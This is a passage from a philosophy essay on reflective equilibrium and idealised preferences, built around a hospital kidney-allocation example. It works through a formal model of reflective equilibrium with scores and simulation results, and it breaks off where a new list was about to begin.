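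The colleague's argument depends on background theories. It assumes that we should judge fairness over whole lives, and that a benefit at 20 can make up for a loss at 80 because both happen to the same person. It also depends on the facts, since someone who is already 80 when the rule is introduced never benefited from it when young. Ruth therefore decides that the hospital should phase the rule in.

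New facts can also upset an equilibrium. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe an example from Manuel Cordes. British law used to bar courts from re-examining cases they had already decided. Once DNA testing became available, this principle came to clash with people's convictions about particular cases, and the bar is no longer absolute. Cordes concludes that whether a principle matches a judgement depends on factual beliefs, so a change in those beliefs may require a change in the principle.

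Ruth stops when she can find no remaining conflict that she would resolve by changing a judgement or principle. A better position may still exist. The full method would require her to consider every principle that might plausibly fit her judgements and every relevant argument for each one. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and compared his own theory with only a few rivals. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, treat the finished state as an ideal that people can approach by degrees. Ruth's equilibrium may also not last. She may have to start again if a 20-year-old who has already lost two transplanted kidneys needs a third.

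### Which judgements to admit

Rawls would also have Ruth discard judgements she makes hesitantly or with little confidence. According to Knight's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz objected that this is self-defeating if the aim is to describe a person's moral outlook. She will probably give up such judgements during reflection anyway, but that is no reason to exclude them beforehand. Knight imagines someone with far-right commitments who also faintly and unclearly feels the appeal of equality and liberty. Rawls's filter would remove these faint judgements, which are the most likely to improve the person's views, before any principle could support them.

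Two contributors to the 2025 collection also favour admitting a wider range of beliefs at the start. Wibren van der Burg argues against admitting only convictions held with high confidence. Michael Schmidt proposes a minimal definition of the method. In it, people begin with their current beliefs and the theories they think relevant, and stay ready to revise any belief. They consider the whole system as widely as possible and choose the most plausible system that their time and resources allow. He thinks a restriction to considered judgements may be justified for some uses but isn't part of the method itself.

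The case against the confidence filter is especially strong for elicitation. In the kidney studies, people wavered mainly on close cases, so filtering out hesitant judgements would remove many of those on which an elicitor most needs help. It seems better to keep hesitant judgements and give them less weight.

Some philosophers want a stricter filter that excludes any unjustified belief, however confidently it is held. Most defenders of the method reply that we can't tell which beliefs are unjustified until we have considered the relevant theories. For example, Ruth's belief that age is like race would have seemed justified at the start.

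### How much weight first thoughts keep

Philosophers also disagree about whether the judgements a person starts with should count for more than those they form later. Catherine Elgin gives initially plausible commitments a presumption in their favour. Without it, she argues, people could make their views cohere by ignoring whatever didn't fit. Michael DePaul allows much more radical change, as when someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and abandons most of their earlier moral beliefs. The two views are closer than they sound, because Elgin accepts that new considerations can displace old commitments and asks only that people not give up old commitments without a reason.

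Beisbart and Brun explain that the method needs some limit on revision, because otherwise Ruth could pick any theory she liked and change all her judgements to match. Their limit is that revisions mustn't change the subject. Someone who ends up denying that promises have any force, for example, hardly has a theory of promises any more. Ruth could just as easily take any consistent set of judgements and call them principles. To prevent this, Beisbart and Brun require principles to have virtues such as simplicity and breadth. A person's starting commitments then give her reason to keep her views as they are, while these theoretical goals give her reason to change them.

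An interviewer trying to learn what a person values has an extra reason to side with Elgin. DePaul's convert may have better values than before, but the interviewer would have to explain how the new views came from the old ones.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

A narrow equilibrium fits principles to a person's initial judgements with only minor corrections. Different people can reach different narrow equilibria, perhaps one utilitarian and another libertarian, and Daniels points out that the narrow method gives no way to choose between them. He compares the method to describing a speaker's grammar. Once a linguist has found the rules behind a person's speech, nobody asks whether the person *should* have that grammar, but we do ask whether a person should hold their principles of justice.

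A wide equilibrium also takes in rival principles, arguments for and against them, and theories about other matters, such as psychology or what makes someone the same person over time. Ruth was seeking a narrow equilibrium until her colleague gave her an argument she hadn't considered.

Extra theories don't always add support, however. Suppose Ruth backs her principle with the theory that fairness concerns whole lives, but her only reason for believing the theory is her verdict that the 20-year-old should get the kidney. That verdict already supported her principle, so the theory adds no further support. Daniels's *independence constraint* rules this out by requiring background theories to rest, at least in part, on judgements other than those the principles are supposed to match. Ruth's theory could satisfy it by also resting on her judgement that it is fair for people to pay into a pension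 while they work and draw on it when they are old.

The constraint is meant to catch principles that fit our moral judgements by accident. A scientific generalisation may agree with every observation so far without being a law, and one sign of this is that it has no connection with the rest of science. Daniels wants a similar test for moral principles.

DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, because someone who invents theories to suit her verdicts isn't following the method, and because enough cases would expose an accidental fit. Margaret Holmgren suggests combining the two tests. This seems right for elicitation, where extra cases are easy to collect but of limited use. If the same bias affects all of Ruth's verdicts about patients, asking for 50 more will only confirm the principle that fits the bias, whereas her views about pensions might not be biased in the same way.

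### Equilibrium about poems

If Sibley is right that no list of plain features establishes that a poem is good, it is hard to see what principles a reader could bring into equilibrium with her verdicts. Murray Smith, whose paper is also in the 2025 collection, argues that aesthetic judgement still has much the same structure. People adjust their appreciation of a work to fit their ideas about what kind of work it is, and adjust those ideas to fit their appreciation. A reader who finds the looser of two elegies shapeless might learn that the poet was imitating the broken speech of a mourner, and reread it as that kind of poem. She may then find that its memorable image holds it together. Or she may decide that "broken speech" is an excuse for careless writing, and revise her view of the category.

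Critics might say that this makes enjoying a poem too intellectual. Smith answers that an aesthetic equilibrium has to include perceptions and emotions as well as beliefs.

Knight suggests that an equilibrium without principles may be possible in ethics too, and notes that the index of one of Rawls's later books defines the method without mentioning principles. That definition requires only that judgements "at all levels of generality" be in line with one another after reflection. This version would suit readers who think Sibley is right, and moral philosophers who distrust theories. But without principles, the reader can't do what Goodman did with "tree" and extend her settled verdicts to poems she hasn't read.

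### Evidence for an answer, or what makes it right

Suppose Ruth reaches an equilibrium in which age may count in deciding who gets a kidney. If there is an independent fact about who should get one, her equilibrium is at best evidence of it, and her reflection *tracks* the standard. David Brink holds a view of this kind, and Daniels does so more tentatively. If there is no such fact, her equilibrium might *constitute* the standard, so that age may count because her reflection supports it. In 1974, some years before his constructivist account of justice, Rawls called the search for equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that didn't presuppose objective moral truths.

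The two readings help to explain the long-running charge that the method leads either to relativism or to intuitionism in disguise. Sem de Maagt's *Reflective equilibrium and moral objectivity* (2017) argues that recent attempts to answer this charge fail. If Ruth's judgements are evidence of an independent fact, they need some credibility before she makes them cohere, which looks like the intuitionist's view that we can see some moral truths directly. If they don't need any, people who start in different places may all end up with justified but conflicting answers. The force of the objections that follow also depends on the reading.

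### Could the result be a coherent fiction?

Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that the strength of a person's initial belief in a moral claim shows how credible the claim is. If it doesn't, making such beliefs cohere may just produce a consistent story. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath strengthen the objection with the example of someone who calmly and confidently judges that we are morally required to kill people at random. The usual definition of a considered judgement doesn't exclude this judgement.

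Defenders from Goodman onwards have answered that coherence can increase credibility but can't create it. For example, suppose two witnesses each independently pick one of ten equally likely suspects as the culprit. Each has a 30% chance of being right, and when wrong is equally likely to pick any of the other nine. They both pick the culprit 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and agree on the same innocent person about 5.4% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 9). Agreement therefore raises the chance that they are right from 30% to about 62% (9 ÷ 14.4). But if both are only guessing, the chance stays at 10% even when they agree.

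So Ruth's judgements must have some credibility of their own before agreement between them counts as evidence. They must also be at least partly independent, and judgements that come from one person's upbringing may be more like one piece of evidence repeated. Beisbart and Brun reply to Brandt that a normal person's sense of what is credible follows actual credibility reasonably well, and that everyone except a sceptic has to assume this. The assumption is plausible for eyesight, which we can check in other ways, but whether it holds for moral judgement is much of what Brandt was questioning.

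Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected that Goodman's original method could endorse bad reasoning. Some people might accept both the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is "due" after a run of reds, and a rule that permits it, so their rule and inferences would agree. Defenders reply that a wide equilibrium includes probability theory, which exposes the mistake, and anyone who still doubts it can count how often black follows five reds. We have no comparable outside check on the random killer's judgements.

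Knight compares the killer to a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches unreasonable conclusions while apparently following scientific procedure. The comparison shows that other methods can also go wrong when people start with terrible beliefs, but it gives us no reason to trust our own starting points.

If equilibrium constitutes the standard, Brandt's charge of fiction loses its force, because there is no separate standard for the story to misrepresent. But the random killer becomes a worse problem. If his equilibrium makes his answer right, he is required to kill, at least by his own standard. A defender could accept this, as Street does with her coherent Caligula, or could hope that nobody would keep such a view after wide enough reflection, but nobody has shown that this psychological prediction is true. Excluding the killer's judgement in advance as immoral would assume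 the standard that the method was supposed to supply, which was also Wright's difficulty.

Beisbart and Brun offer another response. They hold that reflective equilibrium provides the kind of justification needed for understanding a subject, and that it needn't lead reliably to the truth. This is a reasonable aim for a philosopher who wants to see how a set of moral ideas fits together. It is less helpful to Ruth's committee, which has to decide who gets the kidney.

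### Where our judgements come from

Peter Singer objects to relying on considered judgements because of how they arose. In the trolley problem, many people would divert the trolley to kill one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. Singer argues that people could kill each other at close quarters throughout human evolution, so we inherited a strong emotional response to killing this way. Killing someone by diverting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. He sees no moral importance in how long a way of killing has existed, and concludes that moral theory shouldn't give such judgements a central role.

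Folke Tersman replies that someone seeking a wide equilibrium can include Singer's explanation as a background theory, and revise the judgement about pushing if the explanation is convincing. This seems a good answer to Singer's objection, because Singer's own argument works within the method. He starts from a judgement almost everyone shares, that the age of a way of killing is morally irrelevant, and uses it to correct another judgement.

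The reply is less convincing as a prediction of what people will do. Knight suggests that people can use psychological theories to spot the effects of order and wording and compensate for them, but in experiments, philosophers who had been told to reflect were still swayed by both. Ruth may know that she has a bias but not know what she would think without it.

The history of a judgement matters most if the judgement is meant to match an independent standard. If we would feel the same horror at pushing the man whether or not pushing was worse, the horror is poor evidence that it is worse. If there is no independent standard, this argument fails. Parents' love for their children also has an evolutionary history, and few parents value their children less when they learn about it. Singer's explanation should then change a person's view only if they no longer endorse the judgement after hearing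 it. Some people will drop their objection to pushing the man, and others will keep it.

### More than one equilibrium

Suppose Ruth's colleague Tom started with the same four judgements and heard the same arguments. He kept the principle that unchosen traits shouldn't count unless they affect the operation, and gave up the verdict in favour of the 20-year-old. His position is as consistent as hers, and neither of them has made an obvious mistake.

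Thomas Scanlon advises going back to find where Ruth and Tom chose differently. At each point, Ruth can ask whether Tom's choice was better than hers, and she may change her mind. She can accept that he was well informed and conscientious without accepting that his conclusion is justified. If she finds no fault in how either of them reached their conclusion, Scanlon thinks she should say that the two conclusions are equally justified. He calls this pluralism rather than relativism, since the claim that two positions are equally good can be as objective as the claim that one is better.

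In his paper for the 2025 collection, Tersman suggests that people should treat disagreement with someone equally competent as a reason not to count the disputed judgement as a considered one. That would make radically different equilibria less likely. But he admits that it would also leave fewer judgements for choosing between principles, so several principles would be more likely to fit. On the hardest pairs in the kidney studies, where respondents split almost evenly, the elicitor might have no verdicts left.

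Ruth could also have reached Tom's position herself. Beisbart and Brun distinguish two ways this can happen. First, people have limited time, so they must deal with conflicts in some order without exploring all the others, and the order may affect where they finish. Second, even with unlimited time, one position may be simpler and another more precise, with nothing to settle which matters more. They don't think this counts against the method. Physicists face similar choices between rival accounts of quantum mechanics, and a different theory of justification wouldn't remove them. Simulations by Andreas Freivogel suggest that the process tends to bring different starting positions closer together but doesn't always make them meet.

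These replies defend justification fairly well, since two detectives with different evidence can each be justified in suspecting a different person. But at most one of the detectives is right, and if equally careful people often reach conflicting equilibria, we have reason to doubt that the method reliably finds an independent moral truth.

If no such truth exists, neither Ruth nor Tom can have missed it, and Scanlon's pluralism becomes more attractive. Ruth and Tom may each be right by their own standards. If Ruth could have reached either position from the same start, then her values may not have contained a determinate answer about age, and she partly decided the question by reflecting. An elicitor should then report both positions instead of whichever one the interview happened to produce, although the hospital still needs one rule.

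David Copp's objection about change over time is harder to answer on this reading. If Ruth reaches a different equilibrium next year after learning nothing new, she can't say she has corrected an error, because each equilibrium was the standard when she held it. She could claim to have improved if her later view took in arguments she had missed. But then the wider reflection makes the later view better, so the standard must be more demanding than whatever balance she has reached so far.

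### Is it a method at all?

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium answered Singer's objection about evolution by making it one of the considerations the method takes into account, and they can do the same with almost any criticism of how people form judgements. Singer thinks this makes the wide version "close to vacuous". Raz says the method only takes us back to the usual philosophical arguments about which methods and theories are best.

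Scanlon largely accepts the charge that reflective equilibrium has no content, but he thinks the method still excludes two ideas. One is that we can single out some class of judgements or principles beforehand as already justified on another basis. The other is that we should leave some class of considered judgements out of the process. Several philosophers reject the method on these points, including Brandt, who wanted to justify moral views by a kind of psychotherapy with facts and logic. Their disagreement is evidence that the method has some content.

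Scanlon's description doesn't tell an elicitor what to do. Two elicitors could both follow it and lead Ruth to different rules, because one mentioned the argument about whole lives early and the other waited until she had committed herself to treating age like race. Van der Burg doesn't mind that the method isn't strict, and that may be fine for a person thinking alone. An elicitor who wants others to be able to repeat and check the result needs to know which conflict to raise first, how much to change at each step, and what to do when two revisions look equally good. Beisbart and Brun are surprised by how little defenders of the method have discussed such details. Some researchers have recently begun to write the process as explicit rules that a computer can follow.

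## A formal model of reflective equilibrium, worked through

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives rules that determine every step in the search for reflective equilibrium. But the rules require numbers that the informal method doesn't specify, and small changes in those numbers can change which judgements remain at the end.

### Sentences, commitments and theories

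The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about some topic. The pool consists of n pairs, each containing a sentence and its negation. A fixed list of valid arguments gives the implications between the sentences.

A person's *commitments*, C, are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but she can leave questions open, and her commitments may have implications that conflict. A *theory*, T, is a set of sentences called principles, which must be fully consistent. Any sentence in the pool can serve as a principle, even a verdict on a single case. The theory's *content* is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves.

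Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven sentences, s1 to s7, that have no particular meaning, so we can give them one that suits Ruth's committee. Let s1 be the principle that a kidney should always go to the patient who will gain the most years from it, and s2 the principle that it should always go to the patient who has waited longest. Each of the other five is the verdict, for a different pair of patients, that the first patient in the pair should get the kidney.

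| Verdict | The first patient, compared with the second | Most years (s1) implies | Longest wait (s2) implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| s3 | gains more, has waited equally long | s3 | neither |
| s4 | gains more, has waited less | s4 | not s4 |
| s5 | gains more, has waited longer | s5 | s5 |
| s6 | gains less, has waited longer | not s6 | s6 |
| s7 | gains the same, has waited longer | neither | s7 |

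The two principles conflict over s4 and s6, so anyone who accepts one of them has to reject the other.

### How the model scores a position

The *achievement function*, Z, gives a score to each combination of commitments and theory:

Z = αA × A + αS × S + αF × F

The weights αA, αS and αF are numbers from 0 to 1 that add up to 1. The other three symbols are measures with a maximum of 1:

- *Account* is A = 1 − (a/n)², where a is the total penalty for mismatches between the commitments and the theory's content. The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts, 1 for each commitment that it leaves open, and 0.3 for each sentence in the content on which the person has no view.
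- *Systematicity* is S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the content. It is high when a lot follows from a few principles. An empty theory gets 0.
- *Faithfulness* is F = 1 − (f/n)², where f is the number of initial commitments, C0, that the person has since dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

Because of the squares, the first mismatch adds a small penalty and each further one adds a larger penalty. The example uses weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

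The computer takes the person's initial commitments and picks the theory that gives the highest Z. It then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. It alternates between these two steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie, it keeps the current one if that is among them, and otherwise picks one at random.

### Five verdicts and two principles

Suppose Ruth begins by favouring the first patient in all five pairs, so C0 = {s3, s4, s5, s6, s7}. Beisbart and colleagues call this case C. Her verdicts don't contradict one another, but neither principle implies all of them.

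She could simply use the five verdicts as her theory. They fit her commitments almost perfectly, but S is low with so many principles, and Z is only 0.8178. The waiting principle does better on its own. It implies s5, s6 and s7, but it contradicts s4 and leaves s3 open, which costs 1 + 1. Its content also includes s2 itself and the negation of s1, on which Ruth has no view yet, and this costs another 0.3 + 0.3. So a = 2.6, and

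A = 1 − (2.6/7)² = 0.8620

Z = 0.35 × 0.8620 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.9517

If she adds s3 as a second principle, a falls to 1.6 and A rises to 0.9478. The theory now has two principles and seven sentences in its content, so S = 1 − (1/7)² = 0.9796, and

Z = 0.35 × 0.9478 + 0.55 × 0.9796 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.9705

No theory scores higher, so Ruth adopts {s2, s3}. The table follows her from there.

| Step | Theory | Change | A | S | F | Z |
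|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {s2, s3} | adopts the theory | 0.9478 | 0.9796 | 1 | 0.9705 |
| 2 | {s2, s3} | reverses s4 and accepts the rest of the content | 1 | 0.9796 | 0.9796 | 0.9867 |
| 3 | {s2} | removes s3 from the theory | 0.9796 | 1 | 0.9796 | 0.9908 |
| 4 | {s2} | removes s3 from her commitments | 1 | 1 | 0.9184 | 0.9918 |

s3 is worth having as a principle at step 1 but not at step 3, even though removing it raises systematicity by the same amount at both steps, 0.55 × (1/7)² = 0.0112. At step 1 the theory already fits badly, so removing s3 would raise a from 1.6 to 2.6 and lower account by 0.0300, more than the gain in systematicity. At step 3 everything else fits, so a rises only from 0 to 1 and account falls by 0.0071.

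After step 3, Ruth still thinks the first patient in s3 should get the kidney, but her theory no longer implies it. Dropping the verdict raises account by 0.0071 and lowers faithfulness by 0.0061, so she drops it. No further change raises Z, and the process stops.

It is odd for Ruth to give up her verdict on s3. The two patients have waited equally long, and the first would gain more years of life. Nothing Ruth believes counts against giving that patient the kidney, and many people who allocate kidneys by waiting time would keep the verdict as a tie-breaker. She loses it because the model penalises a commitment that the theory leaves open as heavily as one that the theory contradicts.

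Ruth could also have ended up with the other principle. The example is symmetrical, and at step 1 the theory {s1, s7} scores as well as {s2, s3}. If the random choice had picked {s1, s7}, she would have finished with the most-years principle and no view on s7. Her initial verdicts gave her no reason to prefer either principle, and the random choice in effect decided between them.

### Removing a contradiction

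In case B, Ruth starts with the waiting principle and also favours the first patient in s3, s4 and s5, so C0 = {s2, s3, s4, s5}. The waiting principle implies that the first patient in s4 should not get the kidney, so her commitments are inconsistent.

Z is higher if she takes {s1} as her theory (0.9817) than if she takes {s2} (0.9399), because the most-years principle implies all three of her verdicts and conflicts only with s2. So she adopts {s1}. She then has to decide whether to keep accepting s2. If she does, and accepts the rest of her new theory's content, Z is 0.9929. If she rejects s2, she loses an initial commitment, but Z rises to 0.9980. She therefore rejects it, which removes the contradiction.

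She would do the same if s2 were the belief she was surest of, because the model, unlike the informal method, counts every commitment equally. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and say that weights for each commitment would be easy to add, but they left them out to limit the number of free choices. Without weights, the model resolves a contradiction by keeping whichever commitments are easier to systematise.

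### Why the process stops, and why it can stop too early

The process always stops, because the number of combinations of theory and commitments is finite and the computer can never return to one it has left. It can't return because it changes a theory or a set of commitments only when the change raises Z.

But the process may not end at the best combination. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, counts 1,163 possible theories and 2,186 possible sets of commitments in the seven-sentence example, which makes about 2.5 million combinations. The computer checks every theory at one step and every set of commitments at the next, but it never changes both at once. It therefore stops early if the only improvements left require changing both.

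This can happen when Ruth starts with just two verdicts, s3 and s5. The most-years principle, s1, implies both, and if she adopted it along with everything that follows from it, Z would be exactly 1. But at the first step, the content of {s1} includes four sentences on which she has no view, which gives a penalty of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If she takes s3 alone as her theory, the only mismatch is s5, and the penalty is 1. So the computer picks either {s3} or {s5}, which tie, then drops the other verdict and stops at Z = 0.9980. Ruth ends up with a single verdict about one pair of patients, which is also her whole theory.

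Freivogel points out a flaw in the measure of systematicity that helps to explain this. Any theory with only one principle gets the maximum score, however little follows from that principle. A single verdict is therefore rated as systematic as a principle that covers every patient on the waiting list.

### How often it finds the best position

Beisbart and colleagues call the combination with the highest possible Z a global optimum, and a full equilibrium if the commitments also match the theory's content exactly. To see how often the process reaches these, they ran it from 500 random sets of initial commitments in the seven-sentence example. They then ran another 500 simulations with the initial commitments from their illustrative cases and random weights.

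| What varied | End points that were global optima | Share of those that were full equilibria | Full equilibria as a share of all end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial commitments | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Weights | 88% | 65% | 57% |

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran a much larger test, with 200 randomly generated topics of six to nine sentences, 36 choices of weights and four versions of the model. In the original version, 76% of end points were global optima. This share was 98% when account had a weight of 0.1 and systematicity 0.7, and 31% when account had a weight of 0.8. In a version that revises the view on only one sentence at a time, the overall share was 33%.

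The one-sentence version is closer to what people do when they reflect. It is also closer to what a computer would have to do with a realistic topic, because even 25 sentences allow 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets of commitments. So the 95% from the small example is probably a poor guide to how well reflection works in practice.

With the original measures, 62% of the set-ups had more than one best position, or global optimum. The average number of global optima rose from about two when systematicity had a weight of 0.1 to 27 when it had a weight of 0.8. An elicitor who ran the process only once would often report just one of several equally good answers.

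### Whether people end up agreeing

Freivogel has also simulated pairs of people who think about the same topic but start from different commitments. The simulation used 13,000 random topics with two random starting points each, and weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 led to exactly one. In 2,444 pairs, both people had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) it was the same one.

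Only 7% of the pairs Freivogel compared had compatible commitments at the start, meaning ones they could combine without contradiction, but 31% did at the end. The process also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. Real people who discuss kidneys have more in common than two random sets of sentences, so they might agree more often. However, the figures leave out cases that never reached a full equilibrium.

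In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which every individual is certain to reach an equilibrium. They still found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

Some critics suspect that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. To test this, Freivogel ran the process from every possible starting point on 30 random topics with seven sentences each. On a typical topic, 870 of the 2,186 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different full equilibria among them, so the process rules out most positions. But on all 30 topics, every sentence belonged to some full equilibrium, and so did its negation. Whatever Ruth concludes about a particular patient, someone with a different starting point could reach the opposite conclusion and also be in full equilibrium.

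Freivogel, like Scanlon, answers that people who find themselves so far apart should keep revising. These simulations can't show whether that would help, because the people in them never learn what anyone else thinks.

### Whether it changes enough

A common objection to reflective equilibrium is that it is too conservative, and tidies up people's prejudices instead of removing them. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel compared 11,250 set-ups of the model with two cruder procedures. One finds a minimal set of principles behind the initial commitments and accepts exactly what those principles entail. The other leaves the commitments alone if they are consistent and drops one at random if they are not.

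For some weights, the model moved further from the starting point than the first procedure and removed more inconsistencies than the second. For others, it did worse on both measures. It generally did well when account and systematicity had most of the weight. Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative if it gives enough weight to having a good theory. But moving a long way is an improvement only if the starting point was bad. Someone who begins with decent judgements and puts a high weight on systematicity may lose some of them, as Ruth lost s3.

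### Who sets the weights

Ruth's decision to drop s3 from her commitments was close. Dropping it removed the last mismatch with her theory, which raised her score by 0.35 × (1/7)². But she had already given up one initial commitment, and giving up a second raised f² from 1 to 4, which lowered her score by 0.10 × 3/49. So she drops s3 only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues report that their weights lie within a larger region that gives the same results, but the weights are close to one edge of that region. With weights of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12, Ruth would have kept s3 as a verdict that her theory doesn't explain.

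The results depend on the formulas as much as on the weights. Freivogel and Cacean also tried versions of the model without the squares, so that A = 1 − a/n, and likewise for the other measures. In those versions, Ruth drops s3 whenever account has more weight than faithfulness, so moving from 0.10 to 0.12 makes no difference. The penalty for sentences on which she has no view is 0.3, and it is hard to think of a moral reason for choosing that number. If it were 0.2, then in the case where she started with only s3 and s5, the computer would have picked the most-years principle and reached a perfect score.

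The ratio of account to faithfulness also matters well beyond this example. Freivogel ran 276,000 set-ups across ten random topics and looked at the end points that were global optima. On average, 74% of these were full equilibria when account had more weight than faithfulness, but only 13% were when it didn't. When account had more than three times the weight, 93% were. Freivogel then chose most of the weights for later simulations from the region that tends to produce full equilibria. That is sensible for studying the model at its best, but it doesn't show how well the method works for someone who chose the weights for other reasons.

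Beisbart and colleagues discuss several ways to choose the weights. We could choose weights that make the model behave as defenders of reflective equilibrium expect, but then we couldn't use this result as evidence for the method, because we would have picked the weights to produce it. We could let the weights depend on the topic, but somebody would still have to choose them for the kidney case. Or we could leave the choice to each person. They admit that the method would then give little specific advice and might seem arbitrary.

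An elicitor might ask Ruth for her own weights. She probably has no view on whether account matters three or four times as much as faithfulness, and any figure she gave could easily depend on how the elicitor asked.

Testing a range of weights seems more promising. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several choices of weights give the same global optima for the same starting point, so does every weighted average of those choices. An elicitor who can only give limits for the weights can therefore test the corners of that range. If the corners all give the same answer, the exact weights within it don't matter. Otherwise, the elicitor can tell the committee which weights lead to which answer.

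### What a high score means

The model shows that the core of reflective equilibrium can be stated precisely and without contradiction, which some critics had doubted. It doesn't show that philosophers who say they use the method follow these rules, since their procedure could be made precise in many other ways.

The model also leaves out the new ideas people come across while reflecting, such as the colleague's argument that changed Ruth's mind about age. Nobody can add a sentence or an argument once the process has begun. Beisbart and colleagues suggest including background theories in the list of arguments, but someone has to think of those theories first.

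The choice of sentences can decide the result. Suppose the elicitor adds an eighth sentence to the pool, the principle that a kidney should go to whoever has waited longest, with years gained as the tie-breaker. With the same five verdicts and weights as in case C, Ruth now adopts this principle, keeps s3 and gives up only s4. If the added principle instead puts years gained first, with waiting time as the tie-breaker, she adopts it, keeps s7 and gives up only s6. A coin toss decided between waiting time and years gained when the pool had neither principle, so an elicitor who adds one of them is making that choice for Ruth, perhaps without noticing.

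Beisbart and colleagues say the process makes progress because the final position never scores lower than the initial one, but the rules guarantee this, since the computer makes only changes that raise the score. Their better argument is that the final positions also look more justified than the initial ones, for instance because a contradiction has gone or a few principles now explain many verdicts. This doesn't follow from the rules, so it is some evidence that Z measures something we care about, though rather weak evidence, because it consists of the modellers' own impressions of four small cases.

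Like the consistency conditions, Z can't distinguish a good set of values from its opposite. Suppose Tom starts with the reverse of each of Ruth's five verdicts, and his pool contains the principle that a kidney should go to whoever will gain the *fewest* years and the principle that it should go to whoever has waited the *shortest* time. Every number in the calculation stays the same, so Tom can also reach a full equilibrium with a score of 0.9918. To give them different scores, someone would have to decide that Ruth's initial verdicts are more credible than Tom's. Freivogel considers adding such credibilities to the model but leaves them out, partly because it is unclear how to determine them.

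## Idealised preferences: how they are defined and why anyone would idealise

Reflective equilibrium starts from the commitments a person already has. Idealisation, the third method, gives more authority to what she would prefer under better conditions, because she may be badly placed to choose now. Many philosophers who think that preferences create value accept some version of this, but it is hard to say why they should, since their view gives no obvious reason to discount the preferences people actually have.

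### When people want the wrong thing

In an example that goes back to Bernard Williams, a man orders a gin and tonic but unknowingly gets a glass of petrol. He wants to drink what is in the glass, but he has no good reason to. People can also lack a preference that would serve them well. Sobel imagines someone who has no desire to taste pineapple but would love it if he did. Eating some would still do him good.

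Weakness of will is a different problem, because it can occur without false beliefs or inexperience. Suppose a man on dialysis has to limit how much he drinks. He knows from experience what too much water does to him, and every morning he decides to have no more than a litre. Every evening he wants another glass more than he wants to keep to the limit, drinks it, and regrets it by midnight.

Some of these cases don't require idealisation. The man in the bar wanted a gin and tonic, and drinking the petrol in that glass is a bad way to get one. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, defends a simpler view along these lines, on which reasons come from people's basic desires as they are, plus the facts about how to satisfy them. Reitsma also worries that idealisation can destroy the desire it is meant to examine. For example, if the man thought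 hard about what a dishonest waiter might put in a glass, he might become too frightened to drink in a bar again.

In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) replies that Reitsma already idealises without admitting it. Reitsma says it is rationally advisable for the man to leave the glass alone, and it is hard to see what that could mean except that a better-informed version of him would advise it. Jurjako adds that the ideal version needn't go through any frightening deliberation.

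The simpler view can also handle the pineapple case, if the person already wants to eat things he would enjoy. The two views give different answers when information would change what someone wants for its own sake. Suppose a woman has always wanted to be famous for its own sake, and she knows how to become famous. If she could vividly picture strangers photographing her while she eats, she would stop wanting it. On Reitsma's view she has a reason to pursue fame, at least until she changes her mind, but on idealising views she does not.

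### What the better conditions are

Idealising subjectivism is the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. Carlsmith points out in *On the limits of idealized values* that the word "because" is essential. A realist could also think that fully informed people value the right things, since full information might include the facts about what is valuable. For the realist, the idealised person's attitudes would only track what is valuable, whereas the subjectivist thinks those attitudes make things valuable.

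Philosophers have proposed several idealisation procedures, which change the person in different ways. One of the most demanding is Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952). This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no stake in the outcome or special attachment to anyone involved, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. Firth proposed that an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. The observer resembles Hume's true judges but is more extreme, and need not share the tastes or loyalties of the person asking the question.

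The later accounts start from actual people. Richard Brandt (1979) would change a person only by confronting her with facts. He called the process cognitive psychotherapy. She repeatedly and vividly goes over the relevant information at the times when it bears on her desire, and nobody praises, scolds or moralises. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Suppose a woman has dreaded dogs since one bit her at the age of four. If she reminds herself whenever a dog approaches that dogs rarely bite, the dread may fade. If the dread would survive any number of these reminders, Brandt would not call it irrational. He also requires only the information available at the time, not everything that is true.

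In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to be wanting to want it, so an addict does not value heroin if he craves it but wishes he didn't. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. Someone choosing between two careers has to grasp what it would be like to have each one, but can remain ignorant of much else.

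Peter Railton's ideal person (1986) has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination, and never makes a mistake about how to achieve his aims. Michael Smith's fully rational person (1994) has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and has also revised her desires until they form a coherent whole, much as Ruth revised her judgements and principles. Smith expects all fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, which would give everyone reason to be moral. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, finds this unlikely, because immorality seems mean and selfish but not necessarily incoherent.

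The five procedures differ in which faults they are sure to remove:

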